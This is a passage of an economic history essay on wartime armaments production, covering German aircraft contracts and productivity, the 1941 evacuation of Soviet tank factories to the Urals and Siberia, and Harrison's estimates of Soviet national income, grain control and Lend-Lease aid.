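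The system had other weaknesses. After 1939 the ministry often reduced prices retrospectively if it found a firm's profits too high. It cut Arado's profit on fixed-price work in 1940 from 13.5 to 9 per cent of sales. Firms that expected such reductions had less reason to cut costs. Repairs and prototypes also stayed on cost-plus contracts, so a firm could charge the overheads of its series production to a prototype and raise its profit on both. The auditors reported no clear case of this, but in April 1943 Milch invited aircraft firms to repay excessive profits voluntarily, which suggests that he did not expect audits to find them.

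In May 1942, three months after Speer took office, the government ordered fixed prices for armaments in general. Overy doubts that firms would have acted on Speer's rationalization measures without this change. But the aircraft industry had switched to fixed prices five years earlier, so the 1942 order cannot explain the growth of aircraft output. It may have mattered more for tanks, guns and ammunition.

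The American evidence suggests that fixed prices were not essential. Ilzetzki notes that most wartime contracts for American aircraft paid the maker its audited costs plus an agreed fee for each aircraft delivered. A firm gained nothing by inflating its costs, but it could not keep any savings either. Labour hours per aircraft still fell steeply. The fee may have helped, since a plant short of workers could earn more fees only by building each aircraft with less labour.

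For Germany, the effect of fixed-price contracts is hard to separate from that of long production runs. The ministry introduced fixed prices in 1937 and the Ju 88 programme a year later. It applied fixed prices to series production throughout the industry, so no comparable firms remained on the old terms. Fixed prices probably strengthened managers' interest in saving labour, but the audits cannot show by how much.

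### From aircraft to other weapons

The seven firms accounted for about half of the aircraft industry and roughly a fifth of all German armaments output. They were not typical, because they worked on the Ju 88 and Ju 87, which gave most of them unusually long production runs. Budraß and colleagues began with aircraft because they expected the industry to be representative, then found that it contradicted much of what historians believed about other armaments industries. They hypothesize that those industries developed in the same way.

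Learning effects are largest in complicated work, so they should be greater for tanks than for shells or explosive powder. Fixed prices did not become the general rule for tank and gun makers until 1942, and these firms had no equivalent of the Ju 88 programme's early exchange of know-how. Speer's reforms could therefore have achieved more in those industries than in aircraft, where similar measures were already in place.

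Outsourcing may have been more widely important. In their later article, Budrass and colleagues name it, along with learning, as a main cause of rising productivity in aircraft firms and say that economic historians have generally neglected it. Scherner, Streb and Tilly traced the suppliers of the Ju 88 programme in *Supplier networks in the German aircraft industry during World War II* (2014) and found that outsourcing increased considerably during the war. In their view, the division of labour between firms raised productivity at most stages of production. A supplier that makes one part for several aircraft factories can make it in longer production runs than any of the factories could.

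Junkers' figure of 7,000 hours for the Ju 88 may leave out work that had moved to suppliers. The American figures for the B-17 include subcontractors' hours, so outsourcing alone could not lower them. But if Junkers had merely begun to buy parts that its own workers used to make, its spending on materials per aircraft should have risen, and it fell by 29 per cent. Outsourcing could therefore explain some of the fall in hours, but hardly most of it.

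American plants outsourced for a similar reason. Ilzetzki found that plants working near capacity moved about 10 per cent of their production hours to feeder plants within six months of a rise in demand, while plants with spare capacity did not. German firms short of labour had the same motive to outsource, whatever weapon they made.

According to Scherner and colleagues, a wide network of suppliers also protected the German aircraft industry quite effectively from air raids, as General Thomas's office had expected small, scattered firms to do.

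## Evacuation records: moving Soviet factories east

Soviet plants in the path of the German army stood to lose everything, whereas a German aircraft firm ordered by the air ministry to change its product lost months of practice but kept its buildings and most of its workers. From the summer of 1941, Soviet officials loaded what they could of some 1,500 enterprises onto trains and sent it east. By March 1942 the main tank works were building more tanks than they had in their old locations. Historians who have worked in the Russian archives since the 1990s confirm this recovery but have also found heavy losses of workers and machinery that Soviet accounts left out. Much of the recovery's speed came from factories already in the east.

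### Deciding to move

Before the war, Soviet doctrine held that the army would stop an invader at the frontier and then fight on enemy soil. According to Edwards, in *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*, Stalin feared that planning for a retreat would encourage defeatism. Military planners nonetheless drew up plans from the mid-1920s to move important factories out of border areas, where enemy bombers could reach them, as the Stockholm School of Economics' *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance* points out. But these plans did not allow for an invasion that would reach Kharkov, let alone the suburbs of Moscow.

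Stalin nevertheless acted within days. On 23 June 1941, the second day of the German invasion, he told the managers of the Kirov works in Leningrad, which built heavy tanks, to look into moving to the Urals. On 24 June he ordered the country's main rolling mill for tank armour moved out of Mariupol, in southern Ukraine, and the government set up an Evacuation Council. Harrison argues that these orders make sense only as insurance against a deep invasion and a long war.

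But the early orders did not lead to early moves. Ermolov (2010), in *Evacuation of Factories of Armor Industry in 1941*, uses the files of the tank plants' commissariat to trace their evacuation. He says the decision to remove a large rolling mill from Mariupol was made in July (the mill filled 800 wagons). The government did not order the immediate evacuation of the Kirov works' tank shops from Leningrad until 26 August. It wanted half of their machinery gone by 10 September, but German troops cut the last railway line out of the city on 29 August.

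A decree of 27 June set the rules for evacuation, as summarized in *Evacuation of Industrial Enterprises to Kuzbass* (Uskov and Starodubtsev, 2025). Defence factories had first priority, ahead of metalworks, engineering plants and power stations. For each plant, the Evacuation Council looked for a site with enough floor space, fuel, electricity and labour. The plant's director and his commissariat were responsible for the machinery from dismantling to reassembly, and fitters and engineers had to travel with it. Only the government could order a plant to move, except close to the front, where army commanders could.

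Evacuations were hard to time because a factory could not build tanks while packing its machines. On 9 October the GKO decided to merge three plants in the Moscow area, where T-60 light tanks were in production, and send them to Tashkent. The next day it forbade them to ship any machinery used for the T-60 without its permission, and demanded 30 to 35 tanks a day by 25 October. On 19 October it told them to leave immediately, for Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) instead of Tashkent. Ermolov thinks that earlier decisions would have saved much equipment, but he does not find the delays surprising, since the leadership knew what losses a move would cause. Harrison doubts that anyone can say whether the evacuation could have been more efficient.

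### From dismantling to restart

The first big move of a tank industry shop was also one of the best. On 5 July the GKO ordered the Kirov works to send its diesel engine shop to the Ural Turbine Works in Sverdlovsk. The front was still some way off, so workers could load all the machinery of one section onto the same train and set it up again as a unit. By 23 July, 16 trains had left with 1,022 pieces of equipment, 1,000 tons of materials and half-finished parts, 3,260 employees and about 6,000 family members. All the trains had arrived by 15 August. Even so, the shop produced only 204 of the 500 engines the government had planned for 1941.

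Officials tried to arrange something similar for Kharkov, the centre of tank production in Ukraine. On 12 September, with the Soviet armies around Kiev facing encirclement, the GKO ordered three Kharkov plants and the Ilyich steelworks at Mariupol to move. Half of the machinery and workers would go first. To keep tanks reaching the army, the other half would continue producing until the first half was at work in the east. The orders provided for 14,090 railway wagons, two new steel furnaces and houses for 40,000 people. Ermolov admires these documents but considers them out of touch with reality.

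The front moved too fast for the two-stage plan, so on 4 October the GKO dropped it and demanded that everything leave by 15 October. Vyacheslav Malyshev, the commissar for the tank industry, passed the order on to the plants on 7 October, which left them about a week. German troops entered Kharkov on 25 October.

According to reports written just after the loading, the plants had taken all their equipment except some boilers, cranes and other items too awkward to move. Later returns showed that much more was missing. Nizhny Tagil, the Urals town that took in the main Kharkov tank works, received about 1,500 wagons of machinery, although the planners had expected 2,100 from that works alone. On 30 December, more than two months after the last trains had left, 320 of the Kharkov wagons and 700 from Mariupol were still missing. Ermolov counts all of them as lost. The plants replaced some of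 the missing machines with freight that had lost its papers, which was plentiful on the railways that winter.

A good director could avoid much of the loss in an evacuation. I. E. Rubinchik, who ran the Kolomna locomotive works near Moscow, posted his own people at every station along the route so that he always knew where his trains were. He moved 2,590 pieces of equipment and 4,840 employees to the town of Kirov with very small losses. His task was also easier because German troops were not shelling his factory.

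The time from the order to move to the first finished tank varied a great deal:

| Works | New site | Order to move | First tanks at the new site | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 183, Kharkov | Nizhny Tagil | 12 September 1941 | 8 December 1941 | 12 |
| Three Moscow-area plants, merged as No. 37 | Sverdlovsk | 19 October 1941 | 25 November or 15 December 1941 | 5 or 8 |
| No. 174, Leningrad | Chkalov, then Omsk | 11 September 1941 | June 1942 | about 40 |

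The earlier date for the Sverdlovsk plant comes from a local historian cited in the regional newspaper Oblastnaya Gazeta (2025). Ermolov's archival account supports the later date. According to the same account, the plant had committed to start production by 25 November, so the historian may have mistaken this deadline for the actual start.

No. 174 took so long because it moved twice. It was still unloading in Chkalov (now Orenburg) in March 1942 when the GKO ordered it to merge with a plant in Omsk. The government wanted it to reach 250 tanks a month by the end of the year, but in December it made 110. Harrison reports that some factories evacuated in 1941 did worse and were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers, though he does not name them.

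Local officials also ran out of space. In January 1942 the party committee in the Siberian coal town of Prokopyevsk had to house a Moscow transformer works. It handed over the coal trust's repair shops and a vehicle depot, which provided 3,700 square metres, 30 per cent of what the works needed. Tank plants had first claim on buildings and people, so they probably restarted much faster than evacuated industry as a whole.

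### Counting the factories and the people

Most histories put the number of large enterprises evacuated in 1941 at 1,523, of which 1,360 were defence plants. Potemkina and Klimanov (2020), in *The Modern Russian Historiography of the Evacuation of Industry during the Great Patriotic War*, compare this figure with the many regional and industrial counts. In the standard breakdown, 667 enterprises (44 per cent) went to the Urals, 244 to western Siberia, 226 to the Volga region and 78 to eastern Siberia. Most of the remaining 308 presumably went to Kazakhstan and Central Asia. According to a later study, the Urals had 830 evacuated enterprises by the autumn of 1942, after a second, smaller wave had arrived from the south.

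Harrison also writes that the evacuation took about a million wagonloads. It may have involved up to an eighth of all Soviet industrial assets, a figure he calls a rough estimate.

The figure of 1,523 evacuated enterprises is less exact than it looks. Potemkina and Klimanov complain that historians often fail to distinguish evacuated enterprises from evacuated equipment. For example, the GKO divided the machinery of the Kharkov Tractor Works among five plants in different cities, which a historian could count as one evacuated enterprise by origin or five by destination. Many of the documents are also still secret.

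Historians have repeatedly raised their count of the plants evacuated to the Kemerovo Region, a coal and steel district in western Siberia also known as Kuzbass. In the 1960s they listed 50. N. P. Shuranov raised the number to 79 in 1995 and to 82 in 2000, and Uskov and Starodubtsev have now reached 94 using newly available documents. They found 13 plants Shuranov had missed and corrected several of his other entries, including a Voronezh engine works he had placed in the wrong town. Seven of the 13 had sent equipment to the same steelworks, so the longer list does not mean that the region gained many more working factories. Local officials created 33 new factories from everything that arrived.

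Archivists in Chelyabinsk have counted 329 evacuated enterprises, or parts of enterprises, in their part of the southern Urals, more than historians had assumed. But N. N. Melnikov, a historian of the Urals tank plants, has lowered the count of evacuated tank enterprises that started work there from 17 to 14.

Estimates of how many of the 1,523 enterprises restarted range from 1,200 by mid-1942 to more than 1,300, or about 79 to 85 per cent. Some of the others arrived too late or never reached their destination, but nobody has worked out how many there were of each.

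The number of people evacuated is even less certain. Edwards gives a range of 17 to 25 million, most of whom had no connection to the factories. The count can be uncertain even for a single plant. Uralmash, the heavy engineering works in Sverdlovsk, took in either 25,000 or about 30,000 people, according to Oblastnaya Gazeta (2025).

### Nizhny Tagil

As an example of a quick restart, Harrison cites the Kharkov "tractor factory", which left in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. He almost certainly means the Kharkov locomotive works (No. 183), which had built the T-34 medium tank before the war. The city's tractor works was a separate plant that had failed to start tank production in the 1930s, according to Melnikov (2021), and the GKO had broken it up. The dates also fit the locomotive works. Its first 25 tanks at Nizhny Tagil were ready on 8 December, seven weeks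 after 20 October, when Kharkov was about to fall.

The works had assembled those 25 tanks from parts brought from Kharkov. Learning to make its own parts in a new building with a largely new workforce took another three months. The plan for January 1942 was 430 tanks, about twice the minimum of seven a day that the September order had required from Kharkov. Ermolov suspects that the director, Yuri Maksarev, was in such a hurry to report his machines in operation that nobody properly planned where to put them.

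Output of other products suffered too. Tank Archives' *Bringing Tractors Back* (2019) translates an order of 21 January reprimanding the works for not resuming production of the heavy tractor that pulled the army's guns. In February the government replaced Maksarev for a few months with Isaak Zaltsman, the director of the Kirov works. In March the plant exceeded its Kharkov output.

No. 183 had built more than 25,000 T-34s by the end of the war, according to a publication on the region's history by SO UPS, the operator of Russia's power grid. That is an average of about 600 a month from December 1941. The plant took about seven weeks to start producing tanks again, but needed about five months to recover its old rate.

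### Chelyabinsk

The Kirov works had a faster start, mainly because the factory it moved to had already begun the work. In the summer of 1941 the government planned to send it to Nizhny Tagil, but the Kharkov works needed that site, so on 12 September the GKO chose the Chelyabinsk Tractor Works instead. Chelyabinsk had been preparing to build the KV heavy tank since before the war, and Uralmash supplied it with hulls (Tank Archives, *T-60 from Sverdlovsk*, 2018). Chelyabinsk completed 73 tanks in the third quarter of 1941, before much could have arrived from Leningrad.

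Machinery and people then had to cross Lake Ladoga because there was no longer a railway. In October the GKO planned to fly out 5,000 Kirov workers by the 25th. Once ice covered the lake, shipments of machinery almost stopped until the following summer, and some machinery stayed in Leningrad throughout the siege. In Chelyabinsk, Zaltsman had machine tools set up in unfinished workshops, sometimes without concrete foundations.

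The combined works built 514 tanks in 1941, so its output rose from about 24 a month in the third quarter to 147 in the fourth. Soviet industry as a whole made only about 400 heavy and medium tanks a month that quarter. If all of Chelyabinsk's tanks were KVs, a heavy model, the works built nearly two-fifths of that total.

These figures don't show how much the Leningrad engineers added to what the tractor works would have achieved alone. Still, the tractor works had been making only 24 tanks a month, and output rose most as the specialists arrived.

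### What already stood in the east

In 1943 John Scott, an American engineer who had worked as a welder in the new steel town of Magnitogorsk in the 1930s, compiled a report for the US government on heavy industry east of the Volga. He stressed that Stalin's forced industrialization had created whole industrial districts beyond the range of German bombers. British and American military attachés in Moscow had overlooked these districts when they predicted in 1941 that Germany would win quickly.

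The wagon works at Nizhny Tagil was one of the largest Urals factories of the 1930s. It had its own steelmaking, 208,000 square metres of housing and large halls that were still empty when the trains from Kharkov arrived. Evacuated plants therefore needed fewer new buildings, and those that workers did put up were simple and meant to last only a short time. In Kuzbass, too, officials placed much of the arriving equipment in large existing plants.

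As Melnikov (2021) points out in *Geografiya voenproma*, part of this base dated from before the revolution, including the arms works at Izhevsk and the gun factory at Motovilikha, both in or near the Urals. Military leaders had wanted the tractor factories of the 1930s to be able to switch to tanks in wartime, but Melnikov finds that the Kirov works in Chelyabinsk made very little use of tractor technology. The tank builders used the tractor works' buildings and services but mostly brought their own methods.

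The east was less well prepared in other ways. Harrison lists shortages of power, transport, housing and food in the receiving regions, and meeting them put more strain on the rest of the economy. Planners had to order two more steel furnaces for Nizhny Tagil alone. But plants moved to working factories could use the existing supply of steel and electricity, without the wait faced by plants set up in open fields. Ermolov adds that the plants recovered quickly partly because they reorganized their production methods.

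### Who built the tanks of 1942

A production order of 27 December 1941, translated by Tank Archives (2019), helps to divide tank output between moved and unmoved plants. It sets the targets for January 1942:

| Plant | Tanks planned | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Kirov works, Chelyabinsk | 435 heavy | Eastern plant joined by a Leningrad one |
| No. 183, Nizhny Tagil | 430 medium | Moved from Kharkov |
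| Stalingrad Tractor Works | 308 medium | Had not moved |
| No. 112, Gorky | 250 medium | Had not moved |
| No. 37, Sverdlovsk | 250 light | Moved from the Moscow area |
| No. 264, Stalingrad | 240 light | Had not moved |
| No. 174, Chkalov | 210 light | Moved from Leningrad |
| No. 38, Kirov | 200 light | Moved from Kolomna |

The target for No. 174 was unrealistic, since the plant never built a tank at Chkalov. Without that target, the moved plants account for 42 per cent of the planned tanks, Chelyabinsk for 21 per cent and the plants that had not moved for 38 per cent. The order also omits the car works at Gorky, which had not moved and built light tanks for another commissariat. If Gorky made 230 a month, the average target of the three other light tank plants, the shares become 38, 19 and 44 per cent respectively.

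These were targets, and their total of 2,323 was higher than the roughly 2,060 a month that Soviet industry averaged in 1942. The moved plants were probably furthest behind in January. Their share must have grown later in the year, because Nizhny Tagil recovered and the German advance stopped production in Stalingrad. A reasonable guess for the year is that moved plants built about two-fifths of Soviet tanks, Chelyabinsk a little under a fifth, and plants that had not moved about two-fifths. Every large eastern factory that was building complete tanks had evacuated machinery or staff.

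The historian V. S. Simonov puts the contribution of evacuated plants higher. According to Potemkina and Klimanov, he finds that these plants produced more than half of the output of both the tank and aircraft industries in the first half of 1942, and at least a third of the armament industry's output. Counting Chelyabinsk as an evacuated plant would raise the evacuated plants' share of tanks to 56 per cent, and the estimates would then agree. Simonov's figure also covers the tank industry's whole output, not only finished tanks.

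In the worst months, production depended most on the plants that had not moved. When No. 183 left Kharkov, the Stalingrad Tractor Works was for a time the country's only producer of the T-34, and it kept simplifying how it built the tank, according to Istoriya.RF, a Russian history site. The government ordered No. 112 to begin making T-34s because Kharkov was in danger, according to History of War's *T-34 Medium Tank Production*. If the German army had reached Stalingrad in the autumn of 1941 instead of a year later, there would have been almost no new T-34s until Nizhny Tagil was ready.

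### Workers, housing and food

The evacuation preserved the factories' machinery better than their workforces. Only 2,859 (16 per cent) of the 17,988 workers that No. 183 had employed in 1940 reached Nizhny Tagil, along with 1,456 (41 per cent) of its 3,591 engineers and technicians. About 3,500 of the 11,527 employees of the three Moscow-area plants arrived in Sverdlovsk. The tank commissariat soon found enough replacements, but Ermolov writes that almost all of them were unskilled.

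The Kharkov works had lost five-sixths of its workers, but within five months it was building more tanks than before. This fits the evidence from Junkers and Boeing that managers did much of the learning. It is weaker evidence than the German audits, because the Kharkov works also took on the wagon works' staff.

Living conditions made it hard to keep the workers who did arrive. By the end of February 1942, builders at Nizhny Tagil had finished housing for 20,000 people, half of what the government had ordered for 1 January. Most of it was dugouts, and the rest was barracks, many without insulation or plaster. Each person had about 4.4 square metres. Meltwater flooded many of the dugouts in the spring, and some workers ran away.

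The workers who fled Nizhny Tagil were breaking the law. Under emergency laws of 1938 and 1940, workers could no longer move freely between jobs, and more controls followed after the invasion. According to Harrison, the average industrial working week rose from 41 hours before June 1940 to 48 hours after it, and to 54 or 55 hours in 1942. The government cut holidays and leisure time, and later made the whole working population liable for military or civilian service. Compulsion seems to have had limits, since workers fled Nizhny Tagil anyway. Harrison notes that military-style discipline in the building industry did not produce good results when managers neglected morale. Many people also volunteered, including hundreds of thousands of housewives, students and pensioners.

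By November 1941 almost half the population depended on rations for bread, meat, fats and sugar. War workers received more than office staff or dependants, but only soldiers and workers in the most dangerous war jobs could live on their rations alone. Big factories therefore grew food on their own land. According to Edwards, evacuated factory workers still had larger rations, better housing and better medical care than other evacuees, among them women, children and old people who waited for days or weeks in railway stations for somewhere to live.

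### Memoirs against records

Soviet memoirs describe the evacuation as a series of feats. Vasilii Emel'ianov, a defence industry manager whom Stalin had sent to Chelyabinsk, recalled a press that a plant needed for stamping tank turret parts. Installing it would have taken four to six months in peacetime, he wrote, but the managers agreed on a target of 17 days and brought in camp beds and food so that work could continue without a break. He wrote that the men seemed to work as "a single human organism" and that the press was running within a fortnight.

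The story is believable. The builders had already laid the concrete foundations, so the fortnight covers only the installation. Peacetime schedules included nights off, rest days and safety margins that nobody observed in 1941, and Ermolov's account of machine tools standing without foundations shows that the tank plants took such shortcuts. But the story concerns only one press. The commissariat's files show that No. 37 missed its starting date and that No. 183, with higher priority than almost any other plant, needed months to reach full output. Melnikov thinks that the Urals tank industry was not running smoothly until the middle of 1943.

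Some memoirs are reliable. G. R. Frezerov, the director of No. 37, remembered that from 14 December people in the centre of Sverdlovsk had to get used to gunfire, because his plant had nowhere else to test its tanks. His date is within a day of the one in the archives. Frezerov was recalling something that thousands of people had heard, while Emel'ianov was judging his colleagues' success against his own estimate.

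Documents from the time can also mislead. The officials who reported in October 1941 that the Kharkov plants had left almost nothing behind were responsible for the evacuation. Counts of wagons and workers on arrival are more reliable, because managers at the receiving plants had to build tanks with whatever had arrived and had no reason to hide what was missing.

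## National accounts: how close the Soviet economy came to collapse

The relocated tank plants needed steel, coal, electricity, and bread for their workers, and the supply of all four was shrinking. National accounts add up what a country produces and how that output is used, so they show how much the Soviet ramp took from the rest of the economy. In 1942 the Soviet Union spent more than 60 per cent of its national income on the war. Total consumption was half its 1940 level, and gross investment was zero. Harrison, who made these estimates, thinks the economy could not have gone on like this for more than a few months. Historians still disagree about how much American and British aid helped to rescue it.

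### Rebuilding Soviet national income

Soviet statisticians drew up a balance of the national economy in every year of the war, but their totals are hard to use. They left out services and valued goods at official prices, which had little to do with costs. Managers also had reason to exaggerate, because the government judged them by their output. Hidden price rises made the output of consumer industries look higher than it was, while arms output looked lower than it was because new weapons were introduced at lower prices than old ones. Official figures put arms output in 1944 at 2.5 times its 1940 level, but counting the weapons and valuing them at prewar prices gives a figure of four times.

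Harrison (1998), in *The Soviet Union*, started from physical quantities, using more than 250 series for industrial and farm products and long-secret wartime documents. Managers could pad these counts, but doing so was a crime, and customers noticed missing steel more easily than an inflated total. The economist Evsey Domar compared this approach to ordering bacon and eggs instead of hash in a restaurant whose cooking the diner distrusts.

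Harrison valued output at 1937 factor cost, which means 1937 prices without taxes and subsidies. He summed the value added in each branch to get gross national product (GNP), his measure of national income. To calculate the war's share of GNP, he converted the defence budget to prewar prices.

The share of Soviet national income that went to defence depends on the prices used to measure it. Soviet officials calculated during the war that the share in 1942 was 38 per cent at current prices but 57 per cent at prewar prices. By 1943 weapon prices had fallen by 40 per cent, while food prices on the free market had risen tenfold. Prewar prices therefore show how far production had shifted towards weapons, while current prices reflect how expensive it had become to keep civilians alive.

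Harrison's estimates are weakest where he had no direct counts. Consumption and investment are much less well documented than the defence budget and foreign aid. He had to infer the number of arms workers from prices and costs, so his finding that their output per head tripled between 1940 and 1944 is less certain than the rise in output itself. He also had to estimate which industries used the secret police's prisoners. Nobody knows exactly how many people lived in Soviet-held territory in 1942, so any figure for consumption per head is approximate.

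The estimates have also changed over time. Harrison's *Soviet national income and the burden of defence, 1937 and 1940-1944* reports an early estimate that national income fell by 43 per cent between 1940 and 1942. His later reconstruction reduces the fall to 34 per cent and shows real defence spending rising by a factor of 2.3 over the same period. It puts the defence share in 1942 at 61 per cent, and its wartime shares replace the somewhat higher ones he published in 1988.

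### Output and labour in 1942

The table shows value added in the main branches of the Soviet economy, calculated from Harrison's estimates:

| 1940 = 100 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms industry | 160 | 369 | 455 | 498 |
| Armed forces | 141 | 220 | 230 | 237 |
| Civilian industry | 88 | 40 | 43 | 51 |
| Agriculture | 63 | 39 | 44 | 65 |
| Transport and communications | 92 | 53 | 61 | 71 |
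| Construction | 65 | 30 | 32 | 42 |
| Trade and catering | 84 | 34 | 32 | 37 |
| Civilian services | 91 | 61 | 66 | 81 |
| Whole economy | 86 | 66 | 73 | 87 |

Civilian industry here includes steel, fuel and power, on which the arms factories depended. Steel and fuel output fell as much as the output of consumer goods. Output fell partly because the Soviet Union lost the mines, mills and farmland of Ukraine, and partly because the government moved workers, food and power out of civilian industry in the territory it still held.

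The working population fell from 87 million in 1940 to 55 million in 1942, while the armed forces grew from 5 million to 11.3 million. Farms lost half of their workers. The arms industry needed only about 900,000 more people, because each of its workers produced more than twice as much as before. But productivity fell by 18 per cent in civilian industry and 20 per cent in agriculture, which made it harder to release people for the war.

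A count of arms workers alone misses most of this burden, because a tank also requires miners, steelworkers and railwaymen. Harrison traced these indirect needs with an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from the others. He found that 52 per cent of the working population was serving the war effort in 1942, counting the armed forces. A simpler British classification, which counts only munitions-related industries and the forces, gives 35 per cent.

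### Why collapse seemed near

In the first eighteen months of the war, the Soviet government put soldiers and weapons ahead of everything else. Harrison argues that this went too far. Arms factories constantly risked standing idle for lack of metal, parts or power, and their workers were short of food and clothing. The country was also using up its capital. New building and machinery did not make up for wear and tear, and stocks of goods shrank so much that gross investment fell to zero.

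The shrinking stocks are the best evidence that time was short. A factory can run for years on worn machinery, but it stops when the steel or coal runs out. Hunger also killed quickly. On an average day in 1942, about 9,000 Soviet soldiers died, and probably at least 2,000 civilians died prematurely. Many of the civilians were residents of besieged Leningrad or prisoners in labour camps, where one inmate in five died that year.

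Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, uses a simple model to explain how shortages could turn into sudden collapse. People choose between serving the war effort and looking after themselves, for example by stealing food or deserting. The first thieves do well because there is plenty to take and little risk of punishment. As more people steal, there is less to share and the risk of punishment rises, so theft can settle at a level the state can survive. But theft also leaves less for the army, which makes defeat more likely. Once defeat looks likely enough, serving the state brings little reward, while a thief may hope that the invader will let him keep land or equipment. Beyond what Harrison calls the point of collapse, each defection makes the next more attractive, and the war effort breaks down.

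Soviet citizens did sometimes behave this way. In October 1941, crowds in Moscow rioted and looted after hearing a false rumour that Stalin had left the city. Widespread reports described farmers secretly agreeing how to divide up the collective fields when the Germans came. Thieves robbed some of the trains that were carrying factories east. Stalin responded by making defection more dangerous. An order of August 1941 penalized the families of soldiers who surrendered, and another in July 1942 placed police behind the front to shoot men who retreated without orders. Hitler also made defection less attractive by offering Russians almost nothing.

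The model shows how an economy could hold together for months and then collapse quickly, but not how close the Soviet Union came to doing so. Harrison accepts that nobody can measure this, though he has no doubt that collapse was near. He points out that the Russian economy disintegrated in the First World War under a much weaker German attack, and that the Italian and Japanese economies collapsed in the Second when stronger opponents attacked them in earnest. These comparisons make Soviet survival surprising, but they are weaker support for the claim that only a few months remained, which depends mainly on the estimates of stocks and food.

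### What changed in 1943

Victories at Stalingrad in the winter of 1942–43 and at Kursk the following summer ended the loss of territory and allowed the government to attend to the civilian economy. Mobilization also slowed. The armed forces grew by 59 per cent in 1942 but by only 5 per cent in 1943. Value added in the arms industry more than doubled in 1942 and rose by another 24 per cent in 1943. Every branch in the table except trade began to recover.

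Imports allowed this to happen without a cut in military spending. Harrison gives the following figures in billions of roubles at 1937 factor cost; the last row is what remained for all civilian uses:

| | 1940 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National product | 253.9 | 166.8 | 185.4 | 220.3 |
| Net imports | 0 | 7.8 | 19.0 | 22.9 |
| Defence spending | 43.9 | 101.4 | 113.2 | 117.2 |
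| Left for civilian uses | 210.0 | 73.2 | 91.2 | 126.0 |

Between 1942 and 1943, Soviet defence spending rose by 11.8 billion roubles and net imports, nearly all of them aid, rose by 11.2 billion. Almost all domestic growth could therefore go to civilian uses. If all the aid went to defence, the domestic contribution to the war stayed at about 94 billion roubles a year from 1942 to 1944, while falling from 56 to 43 per cent of national product.

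Households had to wait for relief because the first gains went into investment. The army was also liberating devastated regions faster than their farms could recover, so there were more people to feed. Consumption per worker was lowest in 1943, at perhaps three-fifths of the 1940 level, and recovered to four-fifths in 1944. The death rate in the interior fell after 1942, but Harrison attributes this to the earlier deaths of the most vulnerable people.

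The annual figures cannot separate the effects of victory, aid and slower mobilization. Most of the aid arrived after the victory at Stalingrad, so aid alone cannot have started the recovery. But without the growth in imports, the government would have had to choose between a larger army and a larger supply of food and steel.

### Grain and the cost of controlling it

Food had been the Russian Empire's weak point in the First World War. The army took young men and horses from the villages, and factories switched from cloth and metal goods to weapons. Peasants had less food to spare and little to spend their earnings on, so they kept more of what they grew. The towns went hungry, and the unrest this caused led towards revolution in 1917.

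When a harvest falls, the effect on the town depends on who gets the first share. Suppose a village usually harvests 100 tons of grain, eats 70 and sells 30 to the town, and the harvest then falls to 80. If the villagers eat their usual 70 tons first, the town receives only 10, a third of its usual supply. If the state takes 30 tons for the town first, the town still gets its usual supply and the village has to live on 50.

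Stalin's collectivization of farming, which began in early 1930, gave the state first claim on the grain harvest. In every year of the war it took a larger share than in 1940. But the harvest had shrunk so much that food remained scarce, and bread supplied 80 to 90 per cent of the calories in the official rations. Still, outside Leningrad, where hunger and related causes killed about a million people during the siege, no city suffered a famine like those of the First World War. Harrison concludes that collectivization had done what Stalin intended.

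The war effort brought hardship to the villages. By 1945 four out of five collective farmers were women, and most of them worked by hand. Vera Ul'ianova, who lived on a farm 40 kilometres north of Moscow, remembered eight or ten women harnessing themselves together to pull a plough. Farmers who still had food to sell on the free market could charge very high prices, but there was little to buy, so they saved much of the cash. In 1947 Stalin wiped out these savings with a currency reform.

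The losses before the war had been far greater. Collectivization at first brought in millions of tons of extra grain, but it left too little feed. Farmers slaughtered their livestock, and the loss of horses damaged later harvests. The state went on taking grain until millions starved, and it sent millions more into exile or labour camps. These losses reduced what the government could get from the countryside, so Harrison thinks Soviet industry grew in the 1930s despite collectivization, not because of it. The violence also left many peasants ready to consider German rule in 1941.

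Control of grain probably prevented a repeat of 1917, but this does not show that only collectivization could have done so. The two wars differed in many other ways, including the food that the Allies sent in the second. Townspeople also did not always fare better than villagers. In Siberia in 1942, the death rate was 29 per thousand in the towns and 21 in the countryside, even though more of the very young and very old lived in the villages.

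### The dispute over Lend-Lease

Under Lend-Lease, the United States supplied its wartime allies with goods without payment. The Soviet government at first preferred loans, because it feared political conditions. According to the National WWII Museum's *Lend-Lease to the Eastern Front*, the United States first offered up to a billion dollars' worth of goods, to be repaid without interest starting five years after the war. An agreement in June 1942 made the aid, including what had already arrived, close to a gift.

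Harrison (1993) gives the share of the goods' tonnage carried on each route in the conference draft *The Soviet Economy and Relations with the United States and Britain, 1941-1945*. Ships from the American west coast to the Soviet far east carried 47 per cent, 24 per cent went through the Persian Gulf and Iran, and 23 per cent went by the dangerous Arctic convoys to Murmansk and Archangel. Deliveries reached their highest rate only from the second half of 1943, after the German army had lost at Moscow, Stalingrad and Kursk.

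Net imports equalled about 5 per cent of Soviet national income in 1942 and 10 per cent in 1943 and 1944. Soviet official histories called the aid "highly insignificant". The historian Alexander Hill finds it understandable that they played it down, since the regime drew legitimacy from the victory and the people had suffered so terribly for it. According to Nikita Khrushchev's memoirs, which Harrison cites, Stalin said several times in private that the Soviet Union would have lost the war without Allied help.

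Western historians who give aid a larger role usually point to its composition. Tanks and aircraft were prominent in the early deliveries, but vehicles, fuel, communications equipment, machinery and food dominated from 1943. By the figures usually quoted, the Allies sent roughly 400,000 trucks and jeeps, nearly 2,000 locomotives, more than a million tons of aviation fuel, and about 300,000 tons each of aluminium and explosives. Trucks and locomotives carried troops and supplies forward after each advance. Aircraft factories needed the aluminium, and small amounts of American additives improved much larger quantities of Soviet petrol. Khrushchev asked his readers to imagine the advance from Stalingrad to Berlin without American trucks, and said the army could not have been fed without Spam.

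Harrison objects that this argument treats every part of the war effort as irreplaceable. If the trucks had not come, Soviet factories could have built more trucks and fewer tanks. Aid also freed Soviet labour and materials for other purposes, so its effect may have appeared elsewhere, perhaps in civilian food rations. Measuring that effect requires estimating how the Soviet government would have rearranged its economy without the aid, which cannot be done from a list of deliveries.

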